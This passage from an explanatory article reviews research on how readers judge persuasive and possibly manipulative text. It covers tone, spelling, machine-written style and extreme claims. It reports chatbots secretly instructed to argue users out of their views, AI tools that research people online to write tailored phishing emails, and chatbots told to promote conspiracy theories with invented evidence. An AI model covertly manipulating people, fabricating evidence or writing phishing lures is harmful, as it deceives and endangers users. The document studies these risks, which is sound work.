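Two findings give good reason to doubt that conviction is the main explanation. DeepSeek v3 used words expressing conviction even more often than Claude but had no clear overall lead over people, although it did better than people when arguing for wrong answers (35% against 28%, on a narrower set of questions). In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won. There is more evidence for the number of facts as an explanation.

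A model's speed also helps explain why the studies differ. In a live chat, a model can make several times as many claims as a person can, but its speed matters less when people can take their time writing a single message. Most of the results in the meta-analysis came from single messages, many of them written by old models. The contest used live chats, newer models and an instruction to use facts.

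Hölbling and colleagues' figures give this explanation only limited support. Models seemed to do better in live chats than with single messages, but the difference was clear only after the researchers adjusted for the model and topic. They warn that 12 results are too few for this adjustment to be reliable. The main support for the explanation comes from the experiment that slowed the AI down.

### Outside paid experiments

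The people in these studies were paid to spend time on a subject the researchers chose. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI would therefore save campaigns money, but much less than the low price of generating text suggests.

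In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that resembled popular commercial chatbots and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it as they normally would for a month, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

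For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.069. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a yes-or-no vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

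### Too rare or too weak?

The covert arguments may have failed because too few people saw them, or because they had little effect on those who did. Low exposure was certainly a problem. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added a daily economics story and some suggested topics to create more openings. Without that change, the share who never saw it would have been higher than 40%.

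Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the argument had no effect on people who never encountered it, the average effect on those who did was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, but 0.07 is still only a fifth of 0.36, so most of the gap has some other cause.

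Forgetting probably explains part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, whereas many people in the covert group had met the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.14 standard deviations on those it reached, still well below 0.36. They warn against treating this estimate as causal, because these people may have differed from the rest.

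The remaining difference fits with what the chatbot wrote. It typically wrote 54 words in sentences that named basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. The instructions allowed one mention per conversation. When the chatbot argued against basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits.

The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were more persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where open conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The covert chatbot had less room to argue and couldn't deliver the long run of facts that made AI persuasive in other experiments.

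There was no sign that repetition made up for this. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of repetition, and even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks.

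Some users seem to have sensed the covert persuasion. On five-point scales, people in the covert group rated their chatbot 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with the normal chatbot did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are averages over many people, and they are too small to show that any one user could tell what the chatbot was doing.

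A company determined to persuade its users could probably do better than this experiment did. It could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only instructing it to persuade, or steer it towards biased sources. The participants also knew that they might meet persuasive content, which may have made them more wary. On the other hand, the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive subject.

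### More propaganda, about as persuasive

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started to use AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that they examined nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after the change. Output doubled, and the articles stayed as persuasive as before.

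That agrees with the meta-analysis, in which models had no average advantage over people and most of the tests used single messages. AI helped the site by increasing the number of articles, and the extra articles can change minds only if people read them.

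## Checking the tone

A reader can judge the tone of one of those extra articles before checking any facts. Guides recommend this because false claims have tended to come in emotional language. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. It also cites a study of more than 125,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which false stories drew more surprise, fear and disgust than true ones.

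Emotional language was a reasonable warning sign before chatbots existed. Experiments suggest that even untrained readers use it, since on average they believe a claim less when its wording is emotional. This partly protects them from ranting articles, but it also gives manipulators a good reason to write calmly.

### Wording, mood and the claim itself

Advice to beware of emotion tends to mix up three things: emotional wording, such as "Shocking!" or "a disgrace"; the reader's mood before reading; and claims that arouse emotion however calmly the writer states them. For example, "The school's drinking water has contained lead since 2019" has no emotional words, but it would alarm a parent at that school.

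Checking the tone covers only the wording, and a writer can make readers angry without using angry words. PsyPost's *Neurocognitive study finds emotional news impacts social judgments* describes an experiment in which participants judged fictitious people after seeing headlines about them. Negative headlines produced a brain response linked to arousal even when they came from sources the participants distrusted. When the emotional content dominated participants' judgement, doubts about the source made no difference.

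A reader's anger is also hard to interpret. Some people get angry because they believe a false story, others because they recognise it as false and object to it. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024) found in *Emotions in misinformation studies* that anger was associated with worse discernment in the first case and better discernment in the second. Feeling angry is therefore a poor test of whether a text is manipulative. Ruben at least examined the text, looking for words meant to scare or anger him.

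### The same claim in two tones

Earlier studies mostly compared emotional posts with unemotional posts that made different claims, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the claim. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, solved this by comparing two versions of each claim, one with much more emotional language than the other. The false claims in their first two experiments came from Snopes and other fact-checking organisations. For the third, they reanalysed data from a study of training about emotional manipulation, using only the untrained comparison group, who had also rated true headlines.

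| Experiment | People | Claims | Drop in belief with emotional wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,005 | 3 false | 0.33 on a 5-point scale |
| Second | 1,002 | 10 false | 0.36 on a 5-point scale |
| Third | 509 | 16 false, 16 true | 0.35 for false and 0.14 for true, on a 6-point scale |

The figures for the first two experiments come from people who rated the claims without seeing a fact-check. Emotional wording lowered belief in all three experiments, which Phillips and colleagues had not expected.

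In the third experiment, readers' belief in both true and false headlines dropped, but the drop was 2.5 times larger for false ones. The gap in belief between the two widened from about 1.8 points to 2.0, so discernment improved a little.

Every claim, true or false, had one version with emotional wording and one without. Emotional wording was therefore equally common in true and false claims, so the result doesn't show that it is a good sign of falsehood. Discernment rose only because the wording lowered readers' belief in false claims more than in true ones. The experiment doesn't explain why. Perhaps emotional wording lowers belief most when people already half doubt a claim. Facebook's tips, too, lowered Americans' belief most for headlines they already found implausible.

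The experiment used equal numbers of true and false headlines, but most of the news people see is probably true. If readers saw nine true headlines for every false one, all of them emotional, they would lose 9 × 0.14 = 1.26 points of belief in the true headlines for every 0.35 points they lost in the false one. If true and false headlines use emotional wording equally often, it reduces total belief in true news more than in false news once true headlines outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1. Training that makes people even warier of emotion could increase the loss of belief in true news.

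The effect also varied a lot from claim to claim. Across all 45 claims in the three experiments, emotional wording lowered belief by an average of 0.22 points, but the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.27 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would *raise* belief in roughly one claim in five. Phillips and colleagues would need to test more claims to find out whether the effect depends on a claim's topic or on whether it blames somebody.

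Before the second experiment, other participants rated how strongly each version made them feel. Some emotional versions aroused clearly stronger negative feelings than their calm counterparts, and the loss of belief was two-thirds smaller for those versions than for the other emotional ones. (The paper's discussion section describes this the other way round, but its reported results agree with each other.) Readers seem to distrust wording that looks emotional, but feelings that the text actually arouses may offset some of that distrust.

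In all three experiments, people judged whether claims were true. Someone scrolling through a feed may not be doing that, and may pay less attention to the wording or react to it differently. The experiments also used short claims with negative emotions, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond to a warm, hopeful article of 800 words.

### What a manipulator gains by calming down

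If readers already find emotional wording less believable, a manipulator should be able to make a text somewhat more believable by removing it, which takes one line of instruction to a language model. The gain is probably modest, though. Phillips and colleagues didn't test machine-written text, and when Bai and colleagues compared messages from models and people, the models' messages came across as less angry but persuaded readers about equally well.

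Fact-checks also reduce belief more when a falsehood is calm. In the first two experiments, some people saw a fact-check before they rated the claims. The reduction in belief was smaller for the emotional versions than for the calm ones, by 41% in the first experiment and 33% in the second, mostly because people already doubted the emotional versions. Part of the difference may arise because low belief has little room to fall. With a fact-check, belief was fairly low whatever the tone. Readers who never see one are more likely to go on believing the calm version.

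A manipulator who avoids negative language may reach fewer people. Phillips and colleagues also studied posts on X that had attracted Community Notes, which are corrections or added context written by other users. Posts with a very high share of negative language had about 15% more likes and 34% more reposts than those with very little, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count. But as negative language in the notes themselves rose from a low to a high level, the estimated chance that a user would rate a note helpful fell from 63% to 49%. These are correlations across posts that made different claims, and a helpfulness rating is only a rough stand-in for belief.

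Better evidence on reach comes from Upworthy, a news site that tested alternative headlines for its stories. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an analysis of 105,000 of these headlines, in which negative language attracted more clicks even after the researchers adjusted for story content. Each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% on average, according to *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024). Words expressing sadness, not anger, did the most to attract clicks.

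Even this advantage may depend on the audience. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found that negative language had no average effect on engagement across several platforms, but that the effect differed greatly between them. In its experiments, people looking for credible news thought negative language was manipulative and engaged with it less, while people looking for entertainment may have found it more appealing.

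A manipulator who wants as many believers as possible has to consider both how many people a post reaches and what share of them it convinces. Suppose, with invented figures, that a calm post reaches 10,000 people and convinces 30% of them, or 3,000 people. An emotional version that convinces only 25% would win more believers if it reached more than 12,000 people.

Emotional wording does little to extend a text's reach when the text already has an audience, as with a briefing sent to councillors or a chatbot's answer to a question. It can still make readers less likely to believe the text, so a manipulator has reason to avoid it. A calm tone should therefore reassure readers least in these settings.

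### Distrust of people who show their feelings

Readers are also wary of people who talk about their own emotions. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) reports six experiments on how Americans react to strangers who express sadness or fear about climate change. In the first, 865 people read a short news article quoting a teacher who worried about bringing children into an uncertain world. Some versions added that the teacher was overwhelmed by sadness or fear. Readers judged the teacher's response somewhat less appropriate in those versions, but still more appropriate than not, whether the teacher was called Patrick or Patricia.

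The effect held even among people who agreed with the speaker. In the second experiment, 1,200 people read about a mother who supported or opposed teaching climate change in schools. When she said the issue made her cry, people who shared her side of the climate debate rated her response 9.5 points out of 100 less appropriate, and people who didn't rated it 6 points less appropriate. The last two experiments changed the face in a TikTok screenshot and kept the words the same. A sad face made the speaker seem less sincere and less trustworthy than a neutral one.

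Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* overstates this research in its headline. Andrews and colleagues mainly measured whether emotion seemed appropriate and sincere, and found no effect on people's willingness to act on climate change. In an interview on the same page, Andrews says that participants were no less worried about the climate after seeing someone get emotional about it. They thought less of the speaker's reaction, but there is no sign that a calmer speaker would have changed more minds.

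In the third experiment, 1,000 people read an article that quoted either a calm or an emotional person. The emotional quotation made no detectable difference to how appropriate they found the article or how credible they found the journalist. A manipulator could apparently keep a calm tone and put the emotion in quotations, so a reader checking the tone should look at the quotations separately.

### Doubt that fades

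Readers' distrust of sensational wording may not last. In *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025), Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues tested headlines that opened with words such as "Warning!" or "Shocking!", as in "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain." Petrova (2025) describes the five experiments, all with Chinese participants, in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. The sensational openings lowered belief at first, but belief had risen when the same people rated the claims again between two weeks and 54 days later.

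Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it. In the first experiment there is a simpler explanation, because the researchers removed the sensational words from every headline before the second session. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because in a later experiment belief also rose among people whom the researchers reminded of the original headline.

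Petrova reports only that belief recovered, not that it ended up higher than a plain headline would have left it. For ethical reasons, Zhou and colleagues used only true health claims, so the participants were coming to believe accurate information. If belief in false claims recovers in the same way, a sensational writer could gain the extra clicks now and regain the lost belief within weeks. Calm wording would then matter most to a manipulator who needs to be believed immediately, such as on the eve of a vote.

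### Readers who rely on their feelings

An older paper, *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), seems to contradict Phillips and colleagues, although two of its three authors worked on both. In the study, 409 people rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, from "inspired" to "hostile", and then rated the accuracy of real and fake political headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. People with the most negative emotion rated fake headlines at about 2.5, and people with the least rated them at 1.5. Strong positive emotion also went with higher belief in fake news. Belief in real news was almost unrelated to emotion.

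These results concern the reader's state before reading, so readers could still distrust emotional wording. Phillips and colleagues also found that people in a negative mood believed false claims more, but mood made no detectable difference to how much they distrusted emotional wording. An upset reader may believe more false claims overall and still trust an emotional headline less than a calm one. The link between mood and discernment is uncertain, since Lühring and colleagues did not find it.

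Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people to test whether relying on emotion causes belief in fake news. They told some participants to judge headlines by emotion, others to use reason, and, in three of the experiments, gave a third group neither instruction. The emotion group rated fake headlines about 10% higher than the group with no instruction, measured from the bottom of the scale. Ratings of real headlines did not clearly differ. The overall effect on how well people told real headlines from fake ones fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment that used a different recruitment service found no effect, possibly because fewer people followed the instructions.

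The group told to use reason may matter more to anyone teaching media literacy. Its members were no better at telling real headlines from fake ones than people given no instruction, most of whom said they were already relying mainly on reason. Telling people to "stay calm and think logically" may therefore add little if they are already trying to judge whether a story is true, and these experiments give no evidence that it would help against calmly worded text.

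### The tone of the library passage

The library passage has no angry or frightening words, and its few warm ones are mild enough to pass unnoticed. A reader who checks the tone will find nothing wrong, but that isn't evidence that the case for closing branches is fair. A resident who visits a branch every week may well be angry after reading it, but that anger is a reaction to the proposal and doesn't show whether the writer is being honest.

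An angrier author could have used the same figures:

> **Invented text**
>
> Visits to our libraries have collapsed by a shocking 31%, from 200,000 to 138,000, and it is a disgrace that the council is still pouring money into every branch!

Most readers would probably trust this version less, judging by the headline experiments. But both use the same two visitor totals, and both leave out how many people borrow e-books, how many hours the branches were open and how much closing them would save.

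## Checking for spelling mistakes and signs of machine writing

Both versions of the library passage are correctly spelled. Many readers would count that in the writer's favour. This was once reasonable, because careless writing was a fair sign of fraud, but language models have made correct spelling much weaker evidence of honesty. Some guides now tell readers to be wary of text with no mistakes. That advice has problems too, because most people can't tell machine writing from human writing, and honest people also use AI.

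### Why mistakes were a warning

Scammers who sent the same email to a million strangers had little reason to pay for a fluent writer or an editor. The same was true of propagandists who filled websites with cheap articles for foreign readers.

The clearest case is phishing, in which messages pose as a bank, an employer or a friend to get people to click a harmful link or hand over information. In its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that translation, spelling and grammar mistakes "often reveal phishing", but warned that AI could already write convincing messages without them.

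News literacy teachers apply the same reasoning to websites. In a lesson on the learning site Checkology, students look at a story from a partisan conspiracy website and the error-ridden study it cites, and consider why such mistakes undercut a source's credibility.

### What mistakes cost a writer

Readers trust text less when it contains mistakes. In *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020) asked 301 people in the UK to rate how much they trusted short posts about multiple sclerosis, laid out as on a health forum. Five misspellings lowered trust by 8.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Five words in needless capitals lowered it by 6.4 points, and both together lowered it by 14.3, so the two penalties seemed to add up.

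In a follow-up with 100 people, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) varied the number of mistakes. Their paper, *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, reports that two typos lowered trust ratings by 5.9 points and five lowered them by 13.5, or nearly 3 points per typo. Differences in content separated the most and least trusted posts by 28.6 points, so the effect of five typos was almost half as large. When another 30 people explained their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only a fifth mentioned their own knowledge of the subject.

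The researchers had added the typos to the posts, so the mistakes had nothing to do with whether the information was right. Readers who judge by typos penalize an honest patient who types badly as much as they penalize a fraud. Boland and Queen (2016) describe an earlier experiment in which people thought a possible new colleague less conscientious, intelligent and trustworthy after reading an email full of grammatical errors.

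A manipulator can avoid the whole penalty by running a draft through a language model.

### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing trials test what people do as well as what they think of a text. Researchers send harmless imitation scams and count how many people click the link.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people who had signed up for what they thought was targeted marketing. For some, an AI tool searched the web and wrote each person an individual email, a method known as spear phishing. Others got an email that human experts had written for their whole group. An earlier trial by Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people had designed using established rules of persuasion.

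The other two trials took place at universities. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compares 1,386 emails, some of which posed as messages from the recipient's supervisor. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) reached 7,741 people. Given only an email address, their software looked the person up online and wrote a tailored message for about three cents.

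The table shows what share of people clicked. The trials recruited people in different ways, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Trial | Type of email | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | Generic | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised | 54% | 54% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | Generic | 12.7% | 10.1% |
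| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised | 10.0% | 24.2% |

People did much better than AI in 2023 but only about as well a year later. However, each group in the second trial had only about 25 people, and the AI used far more personal detail than the experts did, so the tie doesn't show that the two wrote equally well. The gap in the third trial is small enough to be due to chance. In the newest and largest trial, people who researched their targets by hand still did much better than the AI, although they wrote to only about 100 recipients. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, notes that the AI models were simple and that every recipient had already had security training.

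Generic emails got about as many clicks when an AI wrote them as when a person did, according to Phishing Tackle's account of the study. But AI emails tailored with personal details got about two and a half times as many clicks as the generic ones.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an archive. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those with more personal detail and a more believable sender seemed less suspicious. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

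These trials show that people click on fluent machine-written emails, even when they have had training. None of the trials compared the same email with and without mistakes, so they can't show how much checking for spelling mistakes used to protect people.

### What official bodies now say about spelling

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has gradually given less weight to poor writing as a sign of phishing. A postcard from CISA (2021) listed misspelling and poor grammar among the signs without qualification. CISA's *Avoid Phishing Scams with Three Simple Tips* (2023) still listed poor writing but marked it "less common". The agency's web page *Recognize and Report Phishing* now describes poor grammar as a sign that "used to be" common, and advises people to look for other signs, such as urgent language, requests for personal information and incorrect addresses.

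The FBI warns in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that AI can correct human errors that might otherwise reveal a fraud, and that foreign criminals use it to translate messages to American victims.

British advice is less settled. *How to spot a phishing email*, from the government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, still lists spelling and grammar mistakes as warning signs, but notes that phishing emails are more sophisticated than they used to be. NCSC's *Phishing attacks*, written for organisations, expresses more doubt about warning signs in general. It says that training based on them will catch some phishing emails, but that no training can teach everyone to spot all of them. It recommends confirming any important request through a second channel, such as a phone call.

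Keeping spelling on the list is defensible because a mistake, like emotive wording, can still be a warning even when its absence is no longer reassuring. As an invented example, suppose 60% of phishing emails posing as a bank used to contain a mistake, compared with 5% of the bank's real emails, and AI has cut that 60% to 10%. A mistake would still double the odds that an email is phishing. Finding no mistakes would once have cut those odds by more than half, but would now cut them by only about 5%.

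The example depends on banks proofreading their emails. Honest neighbours and members of patients' forums make plenty of mistakes in their posts, so a typo there may mean nothing.

### Distrusting clean text

Some guides now treat correct spelling as a warning sign. *Signs a Story Was Created by Generative AI* (Lepird, Hicks and Carley, 2023), a one-page guide from Carnegie Mellon University, includes the question "Is there a lack of typos?" and advises readers who answer yes to "be wary". A reader who followed both this guide and CISA's old postcard would have grounds to distrust a text whether or not it contained typos.

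The guide is meant to identify AI, not manipulation, but its advice to be wary could lead readers to confuse the two. A charity worker writing in a second language may ask a chatbot to correct a truthful appeal, and a lobbyist can write a misleading one without AI. Journalists also publish articles without typos because they have editors. Even if a reader correctly guessed that a machine wrote a text, this would barely reduce the text's effect.

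The signs of machine writing are also easy to change. Anyone can add a typo, and writers can alter their style in less obvious ways. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges then saw one text from each group and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. That is a small shift, but the writers had received only a warning.

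Some signs of machine writing go out of date, or may never have been right. The Carnegie Mellon guide suggests looking for common words such as "the", but the models in Modzelewski and colleagues' study used them less than people did.

### Guesses about who wrote a text

The best-known study of how people recognise machine writing used models that are now several generations old. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, and judged whether a person or an AI had written them.

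In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Paying them for correct answers didn't help much (51.6%), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

But people agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, because they relied on the same cues. Jakesch and colleagues compared those cues with the features that actually distinguished the texts.

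| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was actually more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | AI | Human writing |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human writing |
| "I" and mentions of family | A human | Neither |
| Nonsense | AI | AI writing |
| Repetition | AI | AI writing |

The last two cues, nonsense and repetition, were useful. A rule that used only those two would have been right 58.8% of the time, so the bad cues were cancelling out the good ones.

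The study also offers a rough test of the Carnegie Mellon advice on typos. A separate group of readers noticed grammar problems in 14.8% of ratings of machine-written texts and 19.6% of ratings of human ones. Clean grammar was therefore slightly more common in machine writing (85.2% of ratings against 80.4%), so it raises the odds that a machine wrote the text by only about 6%.

People's mistakes were predictable, so Jakesch and colleagues could exploit them. They trained software to predict which texts readers would take for human, and used it to select machine-written ones. Readers judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts that people had written. The researchers called this "more human than human". Selecting texts with features that readers already associated with people was enough to produce this result without a more capable model.

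### Frequent users do much better

Newer studies of ordinary readers are hardly more encouraging. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 judgements from 154 people on short news items written by humans or by models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, participants gave human and machine-written items similar ratings, both for whether a human or a machine had written them and for how believable they were. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or a machine only 46.6% of the time, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

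People who often use AI for writing are an exception. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge whether English non-fiction articles were written by a person or by AI. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines.

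Four of the nine readers rarely or never used AI for writing. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones, so their verdicts were little better than guessing, though their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. The other five often used AI to write or edit. They correctly labelled 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled only 3% or 4% of the human ones. An AI label from one of these experienced users raises the odds that a machine wrote the article more than twentyfold, compared with about a tenth for a label from one of the inexperienced readers.

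A majority vote of the five experienced users was wrong on one of the study's 300 articles. The users had no training or feedback, and they remained accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles or make them sound more human.

Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word and thought that people write more grammatically than AI does. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they mistook many human writers' work for AI text. Experienced users knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and noticed formulaic structures and vague, optimistic endings.

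Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, and a reader working alone can't rely on a panel's vote. One of the five relied too heavily on signs of informality, and so caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those written to sound human. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human-written articles for machine writing in the batch that included Claude's. All the models date from 2024, and knowing which words one model overuses may not help much with the next.

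### When good grammar is no help

Recognising AI writing is also a different skill from recognising falsehood. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) had GPT-4o turn each of ten true South African news articles into a false one without changing its tone or length. They asked 89 people to rate all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

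South Africans relied more on what they knew about the subject, while people from other countries relied more on grammar and structure. Neither group did well. The published averages work out as follows:

| Group | True articles | Fake articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans (56 people) | 3.41 | 3.49 | −0.08 |
| Other nationalities (33 people) | 2.92 | 3.19 | −0.27 |

Both groups found the fakes slightly more believable than the real news. The people who looked at grammar were more suspicious of both real and fake news but no better at telling them apart. The groups were small and differed in other ways, including how often they read South African news, so looking at grammar may not explain the difference in suspicion. Grammar was unlikely to help people spot the fakes, since the model had copied the style of genuine journalism.

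### Spelling and machine style in the library passage

The library passage has no spelling mistakes, as a reader would expect from either a language model or a council officer with a spellchecker. It also has none of the overused words that the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned. An inexperienced reader might suspect AI because the tone is neutral and the passage never uses "I", but those cues misled people in the experiments.

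A writer who wanted to avoid that suspicion could easily do so:

> **Invented text**
>
> I've been taking my kids to the branch on Mill Lane since they were tiny, so this isnt easy to write. But visits to our libraries fell by 31%, from 200,000 in 2019 to 138,000 in 2025, and I think closing some branches is the responsible choice.

The new version mentions a family, uses the first person and leaves out an apostrophe. Judging by the forum experiments, the missing apostrophe might make readers trust the text a little less, but the mention of children could make it seem more human. A language model could write this version as easily as the original. If the parent doesn't exist, this version is more deceptive than the first one, and it would probably pass a check for machine writing more easily.

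## Checking for extreme or one-sided claims

The library passage proposes closing only "some branches" and includes a promise not to abandon reading. A demand to shut every library by Christmas would make most readers wary, and guides that warn against shocking or extraordinary claims encourage that reaction.

A reader making this check asks how far a claim departs from what they already know and whether the text mentions another side. The check can fail because a writer can argue for an extreme claim in a reasonable voice, and a moderate text can mislead by leaving things out.

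### Extreme claims in a reasonable voice

Conspiracy theories are a good test because few claims are more extreme than an accusation of a secret plot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. Afterward, participants rated the theory again. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence.

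In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far.

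The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and got similar results. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. After the conversation, this person was 99% confident.

People didn't seem to notice much wrong with the misleading chatbot. In the first experiment, they scored its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theories. They also thought it gave more new information and was no more biased. However, one analysis pooling all four experiments found higher overall ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theories, which is hard to reconcile with the separate results for the first two. Participants may have rated the misleading chatbot well partly because they already half believed the theories. But they had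 also read beforehand that information in the study might not be accurate.

The misleading chatbot was less accurate. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 26.5% of its claims as false, compared with 11.8% for the chatbot that argued against the theories. Someone has little chance of spotting which claims are false during a conversation.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people also struggle to judge an AI assistant on less exotic subjects, such as physics, probability and logic. Participants discussed questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 21% of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always right did no better, persuading them 38% of the time.

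Checking for extreme claims still has some use. Participants in Costello and colleagues' study named theories, and the fact-checker rated 91% of them false and only 2% true. A reader who rejected all of them on sight would have been right far more often than one who went along with the chatbot. Unlike anger or typos, an extreme claim is part of a text's message, so a language model can't remove it without changing the message.

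Whether a claim seems extreme depends on what the reader already knows. The participants had presumably noticed that their theories were unusual, but they were still undecided. They had only the arguments to judge by, and these moved them in whichever direction the researchers had chosen.

### Corrections and refusals

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have used false or invented information. A second chatbot, which had the whole transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, the person who had been 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%.

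People can evidently change their minds back. But few readers of a misleading article will get a prompt, point-by-point rebuttal from someone who has read all of it. The researchers also measured belief right after the correction, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards. Three promoted the theories effectively. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among all the people assigned to GPT-5.2 with that instruction.

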